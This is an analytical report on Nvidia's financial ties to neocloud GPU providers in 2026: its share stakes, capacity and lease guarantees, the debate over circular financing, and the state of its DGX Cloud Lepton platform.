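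When Dwarkesh Patel suggested that Nvidia steers scarce chips to neoclouds, naming CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda, to keep them alive, Huang called the premise "just wrong". Yet earlier in the same interview, he said that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support, and that Nscale and Nebius would not be where they are today. When asked how this fit with not favoring neoclouds, he said that such companies come to Nvidia for help and must already have a business plan and expertise. He also said that Nvidia tries not to pick winners.

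The two claims could both be true, because Nvidia could finance a neocloud and still make it wait its turn. But a neocloud that could not have bought chips or leased a site without Nvidia's help is in the queue only because of that help. Nvidia therefore seems to favor some neoclouds through its financing, whether or not it also moves them up the queue.

### How scarce are the chips in late 2026?

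Nvidia's allocation decisions matter most when buyers can't get enough chips elsewhere. In August 2026, its finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling in the next fiscal year. Nvidia expected growth of only about 70 percent because its suppliers could not keep up. Martin reports that analysts expected revenue of about $411 billion for the current year, so the gap between customers' forecasts and Nvidia's would be about $120 billion. Nvidia raised its growth forecast to 75 percent in November, which would cut the gap to about $100 billion.

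The true shortfall may be smaller, because customers don't have to buy what they forecast, and those who expect Nvidia to ration its chips have a reason to ask for more than they need. Still, Martin found in September that waits for systems sometimes reached a year.

Memory is now the main bottleneck. Nvidia buys it from three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and Kress said in August that prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further. The previous bottleneck was advanced packaging, the step in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins the processor to its memory. Huang told Patel that packaging was in "fairly good shape" after two years of rapid expansion. He thinks shortages in chip manufacturing last two or three years at most, and he worries more about electricity and finding enough plumbers and electricians to build data centers. If he is right, site readiness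 could continue to determine who gets chips after the memory shortage ends.

Tangermann also reports speculation that Nvidia created the shortage to keep prices high. The evidence for this is thin. Resellers and memory suppliers were under strain too, which suggests a real shortage, and chips may be sitting in warehouses because no building with power is ready for them.

By late November the rental market showed signs of loosening. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". SpaceX rents out GPUs from its own AI data centers. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation before Vera Rubin, from at least $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. New US rules that stop Chinese companies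 from renting advanced chips in Southeast Asia may also free up capacity for other customers.

The shortage had not clearly ended, however. Parekh's figures show that B200 rents were about 9 percent below their early-November peak but still 48 percent higher than in late August. Customers can also be waiting for the newest racks while older chips or small clusters are in surplus. The bigger test will come in 2027, when companies will ship 23.3 million new AI chips, up from 16.3 million in 2026, according to a June JPMorgan estimate that Parekh cites.

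In a surplus, a neocloud would worry less about late deliveries and could more easily buy AMD chips without fearing for its place in Nvidia's queue. But it might depend more on Nvidia's money. Each additional chip Nvidia sold could lower the rental prices that its indebted customers rely on to repay their loans. This may be why The Information expects Huang's attention to allocation to matter even more if a glut arrives.

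## What has Nvidia invested in neoclouds, and what has it guaranteed?

Nvidia buys shares in neoclouds, promises to rent capacity that they can't sell, and promises to pay their landlords if the neoclouds default. In some deals it also receives a share of their revenue. These arrangements carry very different risks, so totals that add them together can mislead. Nvidia spends $2 billion when it buys $2 billion of shares, but it may never have to pay anything on a guarantee of the same size.

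### Shares and warrants

Lenders typically won't finance the full cost of a neocloud's GPUs, and Nvidia's equity investments help fill the gap, as Parekh explains. If lenders put up 80 percent of the price, for example, $1 billion of new equity lets a neocloud buy $5 billion of equipment. Equity also makes the loans safer, because shareholders receive no interest and are paid last in a bankruptcy. In return, Nvidia gets a customer that can afford its chips, a gain if the shares rise, and some voting rights.

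Neoclouds account for only a small part of Nvidia's investments. Nvidia has invested, or agreed to invest, a little over $7 billion directly in AI cloud providers. Dina (2026), in *Huang*, puts its holdings in companies that buy its chips, including OpenAI and Anthropic, at $99 billion. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is money invested or promised and the second is the current value of the shares.

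Nvidia also holds warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. According to Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* for the three months to July 26, 2026, it received three- to five-year warrants in public companies that quarter. They cover $4.8 billion of shares, and Nvidia valued them at $824 million. It has postponed recording most of the benefit as income, which suggests that it received the warrants as part of wider commercial deals rather than simply buying them. Such warrants let Nvidia profit if the issuing company's shares rise, and it loses little if the company fails.

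### Promises to rent capacity

Nvidia has made two kinds of capacity commitment. In one, it rents GPUs outright, as in "Project Osprey", a $1.3 billion deal to rent its own chips back from CoreWeave. In the other, it acts as a customer of last resort and pays only for capacity that the neocloud doesn't sell to anyone else.

In the 10-Q, Nvidia calls the second kind "AI cloud agreements". The cloud company buys Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia commits to renting capacity on it. The cloud company can stop serving Nvidia and sell the capacity to another customer that offers a better rate. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers, or Nvidia's own researchers, use the machines. In July 2026 these agreements came to $36 billion. None of it is due before the end of January 2027. Between $6 billion and $8 billion is due in each of the following four fiscal years, and $9 billion after that.

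Nvidia's promise is useful to a neocloud mainly because banks may lend against it before the company has found enough customers. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia's finance chief, Kress, told analysts in August that "independent capital still underwrites every deal on its own merits" and that Nvidia is not making loans. The deals do take that form, but the lender is judging Nvidia's credit as well as the neocloud's, so Nvidia takes on some of the risk that a lender would otherwise bear or refuse.

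Nvidia also rents computing power for itself. In July 2026 it had another $29 billion of cloud contracts for developing its open AI models and self-driving software. In November 2025 it reported $26 billion of such commitments, up from $12.6 billion a quarter earlier. At that time the contracts also supported DGX Cloud. Some of this money goes to neoclouds, but Nvidia doesn't publish a breakdown.

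### What a capacity commitment is worth

Suppose that a neocloud rents out 10,000 GPUs at $2.50 an hour. With 8,760 hours in a year, it has 87.6 million GPU-hours to sell. If customers take 70 percent of them, it earns

87.6 million × 0.70 × $2.50 = $153 million a year.

It owes its lenders $180 million a year, roughly the payments on three-year loans of just under $50,000 per GPU. Even before running costs, which this example leaves out, it is $27 million short. Now suppose that Nvidia has promised to rent the remaining 30 percent at $2.00 an hour. That brings in

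87.6 million × 0.30 × $2.00 = $53 million,

which raises total income to $206 million. The neocloud can pay its lenders with $26 million to spare.

The neocloud can still fall short if market prices drop. If customers take the same 70 percent of the hours but pay only $1.80 an hour, they bring in $110 million. Nvidia's $53 million raises the total to $163 million, which is $17 million too little. The neocloud can cover its debt payments only if the market price stays above about $2.08 an hour. Nvidia's guarantee therefore protects it much better against unrented machines than against falling rental prices.

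A broader promise would protect the neocloud better. If Nvidia had agreed to buy any GPU-hours the neocloud did not sell elsewhere, the neocloud could sell it the whole cluster's capacity at $2.00 per GPU-hour when customers were paying $1.80. The neocloud would then earn $175 million and fall only $5 million short of its debt payments. Nvidia would pay $175 million for capacity worth $158 million on the market, and it would lose more if it could neither use the machines nor rent them out.

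This loss would be trivial for Nvidia on one cluster. But if rental prices fell for all neoclouds at about the same time, Nvidia would have to pay on many commitments at once, and it would probably sell fewer new chips too.

The commitment can still be a good bargain for Nvidia. At $50,000 per GPU, the cluster costs $500 million. If $400 million of that went to Nvidia, its gross profit would be about $300 million, since it keeps about 75 percent of its revenue after production costs. Renting the unsold 30 percent for five years would cost $263 million, and Nvidia could use the machines. During a shortage, however, another buyer would have taken the same chips without a guarantee, so the commitment adds little to Nvidia's sales. Its main effect then is to send the chips to a neocloud instead of, say, a hyperscaler.

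### Sharing the revenue

In return for some of these promises, Nvidia takes part of the neocloud's income. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing* (2026) describes agreements in which Nvidia buys part of a facility's capacity and receives a share of revenue above a set threshold. Kress told analysts that under this model "we get paid twice", first for the hardware and then from the rent.

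Nvidia does not publish the thresholds or percentages. If it took 20 percent of annual revenue above $150 million in the example, its share would be less than $1 million a year at 70 percent use and $2.50 an hour. At 95 percent use and $3.50 an hour, the neocloud would earn $291 million and owe Nvidia $28 million.

The neocloud thus gives up some profit in good years for protection in bad ones, as with insurance. Revenue sharing also earns Nvidia more when rental prices are high, which gives it a reason not to oversupply the market with chips. This incentive is probably weak, since even $28 million a year is small next to the profit from selling another cluster of the same size.

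### Leases, land and power

Under a lease guarantee, Nvidia promises to pay the landlord if the neocloud stops paying. In July 2026, the most Nvidia could owe under its guarantees for neoclouds was $3.5 billion. That amount falls as the neoclouds pay their rent, over terms of five to seven years, and they had put $712 million into escrow to cover part of any loss. Nvidia records the guarantees as credit derivatives and judged their fair value to be insignificant, so it apparently did not expect large defaults.

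A much larger guarantee supports OpenAI. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to provide up to $105 billion in guarantees for leases on a campus that the developer SB Energy is building in Pike County, Ohio. The campus is to supply about 4.25 gigawatts to computing equipment. Nvidia's liability grows as SB Energy finishes each of nine phases, then declines over each 20-year lease. SB Energy expects to complete the first phase between early 2028 and early 2029. The guarantees cover only defined parts of the rent and power payments, and they end early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. In exchange, the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions.

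Nvidia has also committed to $20 billion of data-center leases as the tenant, and it expects to pass them on to other companies. The leases run for about fifteen years and start between early 2027 and early 2029. They are a firmer obligation than a guarantee because, until another company takes over, Nvidia owes the rent whether or not anyone defaults.

Nvidia has also invested in companies that prepare data center sites. In August 2026 it took a minority stake in Cloverleaf Infrastructure, which secures land and electricity. *Nvidia buys into a third land and power company this month* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia had also recently invested in SB Energy and put billions into Lancium, the power developer behind OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas. These stakes may give Nvidia some influence over the sites that neoclouds will need, though they don't finance neoclouds directly.

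### The main deals

The table lists Nvidia's largest publicly known deals with neoclouds. Information on the CoreWeave share purchase, the 2025 CoreWeave capacity commitment and the Nebius investment comes from the companies' announcements. Information on the Lambda rental and the Firmus commitment comes from press reports.

| Neocloud | Date | Instrument and amount | Votes or board seats |
|---|---|---|---|
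| CoreWeave | 2023 | Rental of Nvidia's own chips, $1.3 billion | None from a rental contract |
| CoreWeave | September 2025 | Commitment to buy unsold capacity until April 2032, initially worth $6.3 billion | None from a capacity contract |
| CoreWeave | January 2026 | Shares, $2 billion at $87.20 each | One vote per share; no board seat announced |
| Nebius | March 2026 | Prepaid warrants, $2 billion | No votes until exercised; no board seat announced |
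| Lambda | September 2025 | Rental of 18,000 GPUs, $1.5 billion | None from a rental contract |
| Nscale | September 2025 | Shares, announced as £500 million | No board seat announced |
| Crusoe | October 2025 | Part of a $1.38 billion funding round; Nvidia's share not announced | No board seat announced |
| Firmus | June 2026 | Backing for the purchase of an estimated $15 billion of server racks | None known |

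Nvidia also invested in CoreWeave's 2023 funding round and in several rounds at Lambda, Crusoe and Firmus. Private companies rarely publish their shareholder agreements, so Nvidia could have undisclosed rights there, such as the right to send an observer to board meetings. CoreWeave insiders hold a second class of shares with ten votes each, so Nvidia's share of the votes is smaller than its share of the company.

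Nvidia's reported 9.3 percent stake in Nebius makes sense only if it includes warrants, which Nvidia can turn into shares for a token price. Before March 2026, Nvidia owned only about 1.2 million Nebius shares, well under 1 percent of the company. It then paid $2 billion for prepaid warrants for about 21 million more. US disclosure rules count shares that an investor can obtain within 60 days as already owned. Even after exercising the warrants, Nvidia would hold less than 9.3 percent of the votes, because Nebius also has shares with ten votes each.

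Nvidia's holding in Nebius appears to be passive in the legal sense, which means the investor is not trying to change or influence who controls the company. But the legal term covers only what Nvidia does as a shareholder. Nvidia is also Nebius's main supplier and can still bargain hard in that role.

### How much of the $170 billion is for neoclouds?

In October 2026 The Information calculated that Nvidia had put more than $170 billion at risk for neoclouds. The total consists of up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments, which Nvidia disclosed for the July quarter, and the roughly $7 billion of direct investment. Four items in Nvidia's 10-Q add up to exactly $164.5 billion.

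| Commitment | Maximum, in billions | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees for the Ohio campus | $105.0 | OpenAI |
| AI cloud agreements | $36.0 | AI clouds |
| Leases that Nvidia expects to pass on | $20.0 | Companies that Nvidia does not name |
| Lease guarantees for AI clouds | $3.5 | AI clouds |

Only the second and last items, which total $39.5 billion or 24 percent of the commitments, are clearly for AI clouds. Adding the direct investments brings the total to about $47 billion. It rises to about $67 billion if neoclouds take over all the leases that Nvidia expects to pass on. OpenAI alone accounts for $105 billion. Some definitions count it as a neocloud, but its main business is not renting out GPUs.

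In the following quarter, the maximum Nvidia had guaranteed rose from $108.5 billion to $118 billion by October 25, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Ohio project still made up $105 billion of it, so the remainder rose from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion. If all of the increase was for neoclouds, Nvidia's lease guarantees for them nearly quadrupled as other investors became more cautious.

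Nvidia's maximum exposure is the most it could have to pay, and the expected cost is usually far lower. If the tenants behind the $13 billion each had a 10 percent chance of defaulting, and new tenants would make up half of the lost rent, the expected cost would be $650 million. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not yet paid anything under its guarantees. That is only somewhat reassuring, because most of the buildings are not finished and the Ohio guarantees could hardly have led to payments within three months.

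Nvidia could pay the neocloud guarantees easily. Nvidia reports that it earned $65.3 billion in the October quarter, so $13 billion is about 18 days of profit. The Ohio guarantees are larger than a quarter's profit, but Nvidia would pay them over many years.

Kress told analysts in August that the "risk is limited", because even if major cloud customers defaulted, Nvidia could move its chips to other customers and its commitments would not all fall due at once. The payment schedule in the 10-Q fits the claim about timing. The claim about moving chips holds if one neocloud fails because of bad management, since another company would probably want its machines. It is much weaker in a glut, when neoclouds would be failing because too few customers wanted the machines.

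### Is the financing circular?

Critics describe these deals as circular. Nvidia gives money to a customer, the customer spends it on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports the sale as revenue. Nvidia can also fund an AI laboratory that rents from a neocloud, which then buys GPUs. Critics argue that such sales look like independent demand but would disappear if Nvidia stopped paying for them.

Nvidia's direct investment in neoclouds is too small to explain its sales, even if neoclouds spend all of it on Nvidia's chips. The $7 billion that Nvidia has invested or promised, over several years, is about 15 percent of its revenue from non-hyperscale customers in the October quarter alone.

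Borrowing makes the effect larger. If each dollar of equity supports four dollars of debt, $7 billion of equity could help pay for $35 billion of equipment. The capacity commitments and lease guarantees bring in further loans that lenders would otherwise have refused or made only at a higher interest rate. Nobody outside these companies can say how many of the purchases would have happened anyway, which matters more than how much cash Nvidia has put in.

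Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in the six months to July 2026, equal to 24 percent of its revenue for the period. It had spent $1.2 billion in the same six months a year earlier. Not all of the $42.4 billion will return to Nvidia as revenue, because some of it went to companies that don't buy or rent its chips, and those that do also have to pay for salaries and electricity.

Nvidia has also let some customers pay later. Tunguz calculates that Nvidia's average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter, while the amount customers owed it grew 64 percent. This is weak evidence about neoclouds, because Kress attributed the change to large customers with investment-grade credit ratings, which most neoclouds lack.

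Huang has dismissed the concern about circular financing. He said he was "delighted" for Nvidia to make such investments, according to Axios' *Nvidia projects 70% revenue growth in 2028* (2026). Nvidia argues that customers want more computing power than neoclouds can supply, and that neoclouds lack the capital to build it. In August, Nvidia also said that one laboratory had driven the expansion a year earlier, while several large ones and many start-ups were now expanding at once. If this is right, Nvidia's money helps neoclouds meet existing demand rather than creating false demand.

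The two accounts imply different outcomes when outside investors pull back. If demand is real and only capital is short, neoclouds should have full data centers and signed contracts while they struggle to raise money. If Nvidia is creating the demand, its customers should have trouble renting out the GPUs they have already bought.

### The strain of autumn 2026

Firmus, an Australian neocloud, was the first to run into serious trouble. In early October it withdrew a planned stock market listing after failing to win over global investors. It had sought up to $5.5 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion. Later that month, shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, another GPU cloud, fell between 15 and 20 percent in a week, and the yield on some CoreWeave bonds passed 15 percent. Lambda also pulled or postponed its plans to list, and Nscale did not go ahead with the listing for which it had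 published documents in September.

On October 22 Huang told CNBC that demand for neoclouds was "off the charts". He has also said that they find it hard to raise capital even though demand for computing is strong. The evidence from this period mostly supports him on demand. GPU rental prices were still rising in October, neoclouds' machines were full, and CoreWeave had years of contracted revenue ahead of it. Investors were still worried about the neoclouds themselves.

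CoreWeave got new loans backed by customer contracts at less than half the interest rate that investors demanded on some of its unsecured bonds. Investors were evidently more confident that CoreWeave's customers would pay than that CoreWeave would have enough left to repay bondholders after paying its other lenders. Their doubts about CoreWeave were reasonable, since its operating income does not cover its interest costs.

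"Capital is short" is also a flattering description of what happened to Firmus, which could not raise money on the terms its owners wanted. John Pearce, chief investment officer of a large Australian pension fund, said that Firmus had a compelling story but not "a compelling valuation". Investors like Pearce had money and might have bought the shares at a lower price.

The charge of circularity also fits Firmus best. Nvidia had taken part in Firmus's last three funding rounds and agreed in June to back its purchase of racks holding at least 170,000 GPUs. After the listing failed, The Information reported that Nvidia was discussing investing hundreds of millions of dollars more. Firmus was trying to raise at least $2 billion privately, so other investors would have to provide most of the money. But if Nvidia's investment persuades them to join, or allows Firmus to keep a valuation that public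 investors refused, Nvidia will have helped to fund the purchase of its own GPUs.

The strain hit some neoclouds harder than others. Huang said in October that CoreWeave would not need another backstop from Nvidia, and CoreWeave's chief executive privately blamed younger companies such as Firmus for hurting the sector's reputation. Even so, CoreWeave expects some of its 2027 capital to come from hardware partners such as Nvidia. This funding could be equity or later payment dates instead of a guarantee, but it would still tie CoreWeave more closely to its supplier.

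Nvidia has changed its terms in response to the market. Parekh reports that it now offers shorter credit support in exchange for a smaller share of revenue. It is also trying to bring in outside money through a planned $500 billion financing framework with Blackstone and others. Dina reports that it has talked to insurers about loans backed by its chips. If these efforts succeed, neoclouds will depend less on Nvidia's balance sheet, and a much wider group of investors will have a stake in the resale value of GPUs.

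The softer rental market of late November will be a harder test of Nvidia's defense than October was. In October, investors hesitated even though neoclouds could fill their machines. If prices keep falling in 2027, Nvidia may have to rent capacity that nobody else wants and start paying the sums it has promised.

### What can a guarantor demand without voting control?

Nvidia controls none of these companies through its shares. Its influence comes mainly from the terms it can set in its deals. The clearest example is the Ohio agreement, under which the campus will exclude almost all rival AI systems in return for Nvidia's guarantees, even though Nvidia owns neither the campus nor OpenAI. A minority shareholder would be unlikely to win such a rule by voting. The AI cloud agreements also depend on the cloud company buying Nvidia's hardware, although the 10-Q doesn't mention any ban on using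 AMD's chips elsewhere.

Nvidia has less room to make demands after it signs. It presumably cannot withdraw a guarantee whenever a neocloud displeases it, because landlords and lenders would give little weight to a guarantee with that condition. The AI cloud agreements also let the neocloud drop Nvidia as a tenant when someone else pays more. As described in the 10-Q, they do not let Nvidia choose the neocloud's customers or set its prices.

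But a growing neocloud soon has to finance another building and the next generation of GPUs, often before it has repaid its last loans. If Nvidia's support made the previous project possible, the neocloud has good reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia before the next one, even if no contract requires it to. Nvidia also decides when the chips arrive, so a neocloud in a dispute with Nvidia could lose both its financing and its place in the queue for chips. This pressure is strongest when other investors are unwilling to fund neoclouds, as in autumn 2026.

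Nvidia has the most direct control over the buildings it leases itself, because it can decide which company takes over each lease and on what conditions. Powered sites are scarce, so these decisions could determine which neoclouds grow. Nvidia has not said how it will choose the companies.

A default could also increase Nvidia's influence. A guarantor that pays a debt can usually claim the money back from the debtor, and it may be able to negotiate to take over the lease or bring in a new tenant. Nvidia would be unusually well placed to find one because it knows which other companies are waiting for space. No neocloud default has yet shown what rights Nvidia has under these guarantees or how it would use them.

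Nvidia also depends on the neoclouds it backs. If one fails after Nvidia has guaranteed billions of dollars of its leases, Nvidia has to pay the landlords, loses a customer, and may see lenders pull back from other neoclouds. A threat to withhold support from such a company would therefore not be very believable. Firmus may have benefited from this. Nvidia had already backed an estimated $15 billion of its purchases, and in October, within weeks of Firmus's failed listing, Nvidia began discussing a new investment.

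## What is DGX Cloud Lepton, and did it become a marketplace?

DGX Cloud Lepton is an Nvidia platform for running AI work on GPUs at many different cloud companies. Developers use the same website and tools regardless of which company owns the machines. When Nvidia announced Lepton in May 2025, it also promised a marketplace where developers could find and rent GPUs. The tools exist, but Nvidia's public documents from 2026 don't describe a way to choose a GPU from a list and pay for it.

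### DGX Cloud, the first attempt

Nvidia had already tried renting out GPUs itself. In early 2023 it launched DGX Cloud on servers that it rented from several large cloud providers. It added its own software and support and sold the package to banks, drug makers and other businesses. The price was about $37,000 a month for a machine with eight GPUs, such as H100s. That comes to about $6.30 per GPU-hour if the customer keeps the machine busy all month.

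Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly backs away from its effort* gives several reasons why the service struggled. It cost more than ordinary GPU machines, and the hyperscalers were cutting their H100 prices. It did not always fit well with the tools customers already used, and Nvidia and the hosting cloud split the support work. The price was high partly because Nvidia had to cover the rent it owed the hosting cloud before it could earn anything.

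In April 2025, Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, stopped offering its users training on DGX Cloud. Simon announced the change on Hugging Face's forum in *Nvidia DGX Cloud Training service and Nvidia NIM API (serverless) deprecation*, without giving a reason.

In September 2025, The Information reported that Nvidia was making less effort to attract businesses to DGX Cloud and planned to use it mainly for its own researchers. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia rumored to focus DGX Cloud on own research*, which summarizes the report, insiders said outside demand had stayed low, partly because of the price. Nvidia had committed about $13 billion to renting its own chips back from Amazon and other large clouds, and resold some capacity to customers such as the drug maker Amgen and the software company ServiceNow. Nvidia denied any change of strategy. Alexis Black Bjorlin,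 who ran the cloud business, said DGX Cloud was fully booked and would keep growing.

Both accounts could be true, because Nvidia's own researchers could have filled the machines that outside customers didn't want. Later events fit The Information's account of where the service was heading. In December 2025 The Information reported that Nvidia had reorganized the cloud team and reassigned its head. TelecomLive's *Nvidia may have just admitted that it cannot take Amazon, Google* identifies the head as Bjorlin. Tom's Hardware reports that the team joined Nvidia's engineering organization, where its work includes developing AI models and testing new chips. Nvidia still rented cloud capacity, however, and its commitments for that capacity had roughly doubled that autumn.

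### Buying Lepton AI

In spring 2025, Nvidia bought Lepton AI, a start-up with about 20 employees. TechNode's *NVIDIA acquires Chinese GPU cloud startup Lepton AI* (2025) puts the price at several hundred million dollars, and SemiAnalysis later reported $700 million. At the higher figure, Nvidia would have paid about $35 million per employee, presumably for people and software more than for an established business. The founders, Jia Yangqing and Bai Junjie, joined Nvidia. Jia, a former vice president at Alibaba, created Caffe, an early open-source program for training neural networks.

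Lepton AI rented out Nvidia servers and developed software for managing work on them. It billed customers itself, through credits or invoices. When a payment failed, it suspended the customer's workspace, so they could still reach their data but couldn't run anything until they paid. Because Lepton AI already had a billing system when Nvidia acquired it, a lack of billing software probably doesn't explain why developers can't simply buy GPUs on Lepton today.

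Lepton let Nvidia reach developers without first renting machines, because other clouds would supply the GPUs and bear the risk that they went unrented. Nvidia could benefit even if it charged nothing. ABI Research's *NVIDIA GTC in Paris Brings a Boost to the Burgeoning European Neocloud*, a 2025 analyst note, argues that Lepton would keep developers on Nvidia's hardware and software, help sell paid products such as Nvidia AI Enterprise, and increase demand for new chips.

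### The launch and its partners

Nvidia announced Lepton as a platform with a "compute marketplace" that would connect developers to "tens of thousands of GPUs". The first partners included CoreWeave, Crusoe, Firmus, Foxconn, GMI Cloud, Lambda and Yotta Data Services. In June 2025, Nvidia opened early access and promoted the platform in Europe. It named eight clouds that had made GPUs available: Amazon Web Services, Firebird, Fluidstack, Mistral AI, Nebius, Nscale, Scaleway and Together AI. ABI Research also lists Microsoft and Hydra Host as contributors. Hugging Face, which had dropped DGX Cloud two months earlier, planned to add Lepton to a service through which researchers rent training clusters.

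The list covers much of the neocloud industry, but it is weak evidence that cloud companies were enthusiastic about Lepton. CoreWeave, Crusoe, Firmus, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale have all received money from Nvidia, some of it after they joined Lepton. A company that had Nvidia's support, or hoped for it, had a reason to let Nvidia name it as a partner. Nvidia did not say how many GPUs each partner had agreed to provide, for how long or at what price.

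### How a developer uses Lepton

A developer starts with a workspace, which holds a team's members, settings, passwords and storage. Lepton creates one when the developer logs in with an Nvidia cloud account. In June 2026, Nvidia's documentation page *Workspace* still described Lepton as being in early access. Users had to apply to have their workspace activated before they could use it, and Nvidia reviewed each application.

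The workspace then needs a node group, which is a dedicated set of servers (nodes) with the same type of GPU. A team that rents H100s from one cloud and B200s from another would therefore create two groups. The team can share a group between workspaces so that different departments can use the same machines.

Once a node group contains machines, the team can run three kinds of work on it:

- A dev pod is an interactive session in which a programmer writes and tests code on a GPU.
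- A batch job runs without supervision, often on many servers at once, and suits training or the preparation of large data sets.
- An endpoint is an address at which other programs can use a finished model. Lepton starts more copies of the model when demand rises and shuts some down when it falls.

A small company might debug its training program in a dev pod, train the model overnight as a batch job, and put it online as an endpoint. If the company later moves to a cheaper cloud, it can connect the new machines and keep the same routine, because it packs its software in containers, which run much the same way on any suitable server.

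Lepton helps a developer choose where to run a job, but it can't combine spare servers from several clouds into one cluster for training a large model. The ordinary internet is far too slow to replace the fast network inside a training cluster. For training on more than one server, Nvidia tells customers to set up that network by following their cloud provider's instructions.

### Bringing your own compute

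Most of Nvidia's public instructions cover "bring your own compute" (BYOC), in which customers connect machines they already own or rent. Under Nvidia's *BYOC Requirements*, the customer must have full administrative (root) access to the server. The server must run a recent version of the Ubuntu operating system and have at least 256 gigabytes of memory and 640 gigabytes of storage per GPU, so a typical eight-GPU server needs about two terabytes of memory and five of storage. The server must also pass Nvidia's network test, which uses NCCL, Nvidia's software for moving data between GPUs. The test can reveal a slow or faulty connection before the customer starts a long job.

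Nvidia's *Add Machines* describes two ways to connect a server. In the first, the customer gives Lepton the server's address and runs a command that authorizes Lepton to log in, and Lepton does the rest. In the second, the customer runs a temporary command on the server, which then joins the node group. Both methods leave four Lepton programs on the machine.

| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| GPUd | Checks the health of the GPUs and the server, and can enroll the machine in a node group |
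| containerd | Starts and stops the containers in which jobs run |
| kubelet | Receives instructions from Kubernetes about which jobs to run on the server, and reports back on them |
| tailscale | Creates an encrypted private network over the internet, so that machines in different places can reach each other |

Together, these programs let Lepton manage a server in someone else's data center. It can connect to the server through tailscale, send it a job through kubelet, and have containerd run the job. GPUd checks the server against values the customer has set, such as the number of GPUs and the minimum speed of the InfiniBand network. According to Nvidia, the platform stops sending jobs to unhealthy machines. A customer who leaves can release the machine, and Lepton removes what it installed.

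Nvidia warns that installation can fail if a server already has its own versions of these programs. Many neoclouds sell managed Kubernetes, and servers in such a service normally run kubelet already, and often containerd. A customer would probably have to rent plain machines instead and let Lepton manage them. The neocloud would still earn rent, but it would lose a chance to sell the software that distinguishes it from competitors.

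Nvidia's requirements concern the machine and don't mention the cloud company's consent. A customer with root access can apparently connect a rented server to Lepton even if the cloud company has declined to become a partner, unless the rental contract forbids this.

### Managed node groups

Nvidia also offers managed node groups, in which the customer does not supply the machines. According to Nvidia's *Node Group*, a technical account manager (an Nvidia employee who looks after particular customers) creates these groups for the customer. Lepton manages all the resources in them.

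Nvidia does not say where the GPUs for this option come from, which customers qualify, how long they must commit or what they pay. A managed group could run on a partner's cloud or on capacity that Nvidia has rented. Customers may well be able to get GPUs through Lepton this way, but only after talking to Nvidia, much as a company negotiates a large contract with a neocloud. On a marketplace such as Vast.ai, by contrast, buyers can compare offers and rent a machine without talking to the operator's staff.

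### From "tens of thousands of GPUs" to an empty group

The launch led many people to think Lepton would work more like such a marketplace. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Launches GPU Marketplace to Broaden Access to Its Chips* reported that when a cloud provider had idle GPUs between jobs, another developer could use them through Lepton. This would have helped neoclouds keep their chips in use.

The product was more modest from the start. ABI Research noted in 2025 that Lepton supported machines customers already owned or rented, and that Nvidia only planned to add on-demand access. In its June 2025 introduction, Nvidia wrote that developers could get computing power through "bring-your-own-capacity options from partners". That seems to have meant renting machines from a partner and then connecting them to Lepton.

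More than a year later, the documentation still offered little else to ordinary users. In August 2026, Nvidia told users that a new node group is empty by default and that they should add their own machines to it. By July, Nvidia's product page described Lepton as a platform that "unifies your compute", which describes BYOC well. Further down, the page still mentioned a marketplace and a global network of providers, but listed no offers or prices and gave no way to place an order.

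Nvidia's latest description of Lepton, the September 2026 *Introduction*, is broader. It presents Lepton as a fully managed platform with flexible GPU options, on which customers can use managed machines or their own. So Nvidia has neither withdrawn the product nor dropped the idea of supplying GPUs with it. But its documents still lack a list of available machines, the sellers' prices and a way to pay, all of which a buyer would expect from a marketplace.

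It isn't clear how open the platform is. In January 2026 Nvidia removed the information about early access from its introduction to Lepton, which might suggest that anyone could now use the platform. But the workspace instructions still required an application in June. Nvidia may have forgotten to update them.

### Who sends the bill?

Under BYOC, customers who rent their machines keep paying the cloud company under their existing contract. Nvidia doesn't publish a price list for Lepton, a commission rate for providers or a fee for connecting a machine. When Lepton launched, ABI Research described it as free but thought Nvidia might later charge marketplace fees or sell premium features.

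*DGX Cloud Lepton Pricing 2026*, a blog post by Spheron, which runs a competing service, also finds no Nvidia price list and says customers pay whatever the partner that "fills your request" charges. That would be normal for a broker, but Nvidia's documentation does not describe customers posting requests for providers to fill.

It is harder to tell who bills customers for managed groups. It could be Nvidia, as with DGX Cloud, or the cloud company. Nvidia lists "billing settings" among the features of a workspace, so some customers may pay through Lepton, but Nvidia doesn't explain what they pay for.

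| Service | Who supplies the GPUs | Who bills for them | Public price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Cloud | Nvidia, mostly with capacity rented from other clouds | Nvidia | About $37,000 a month per instance in 2023 |
| Lepton, own compute | The customer, who owns or rents them | The customer's cloud company, if they are rented | None for Lepton |
| Lepton, managed | Not public, arranged by an Nvidia account manager | Not public | None |

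In DGX Cloud, Nvidia is the seller. Under its September 2025 terms, customers pay Nvidia a subscription for each node and owe the fees for the whole subscription period even if they move to another cloud early. A BYOC customer, by contrast, can release its machines from Lepton and keep renting them from the same provider.

### Does anyone use it?

Nvidia has not published how many users Lepton has, how many GPUs they have connected or how many hours they have run. The "tens of thousands" of GPUs mentioned at launch were those that developers would be able to reach through partners. Even if the partners had that many, customers may not have run anything on them through Lepton.

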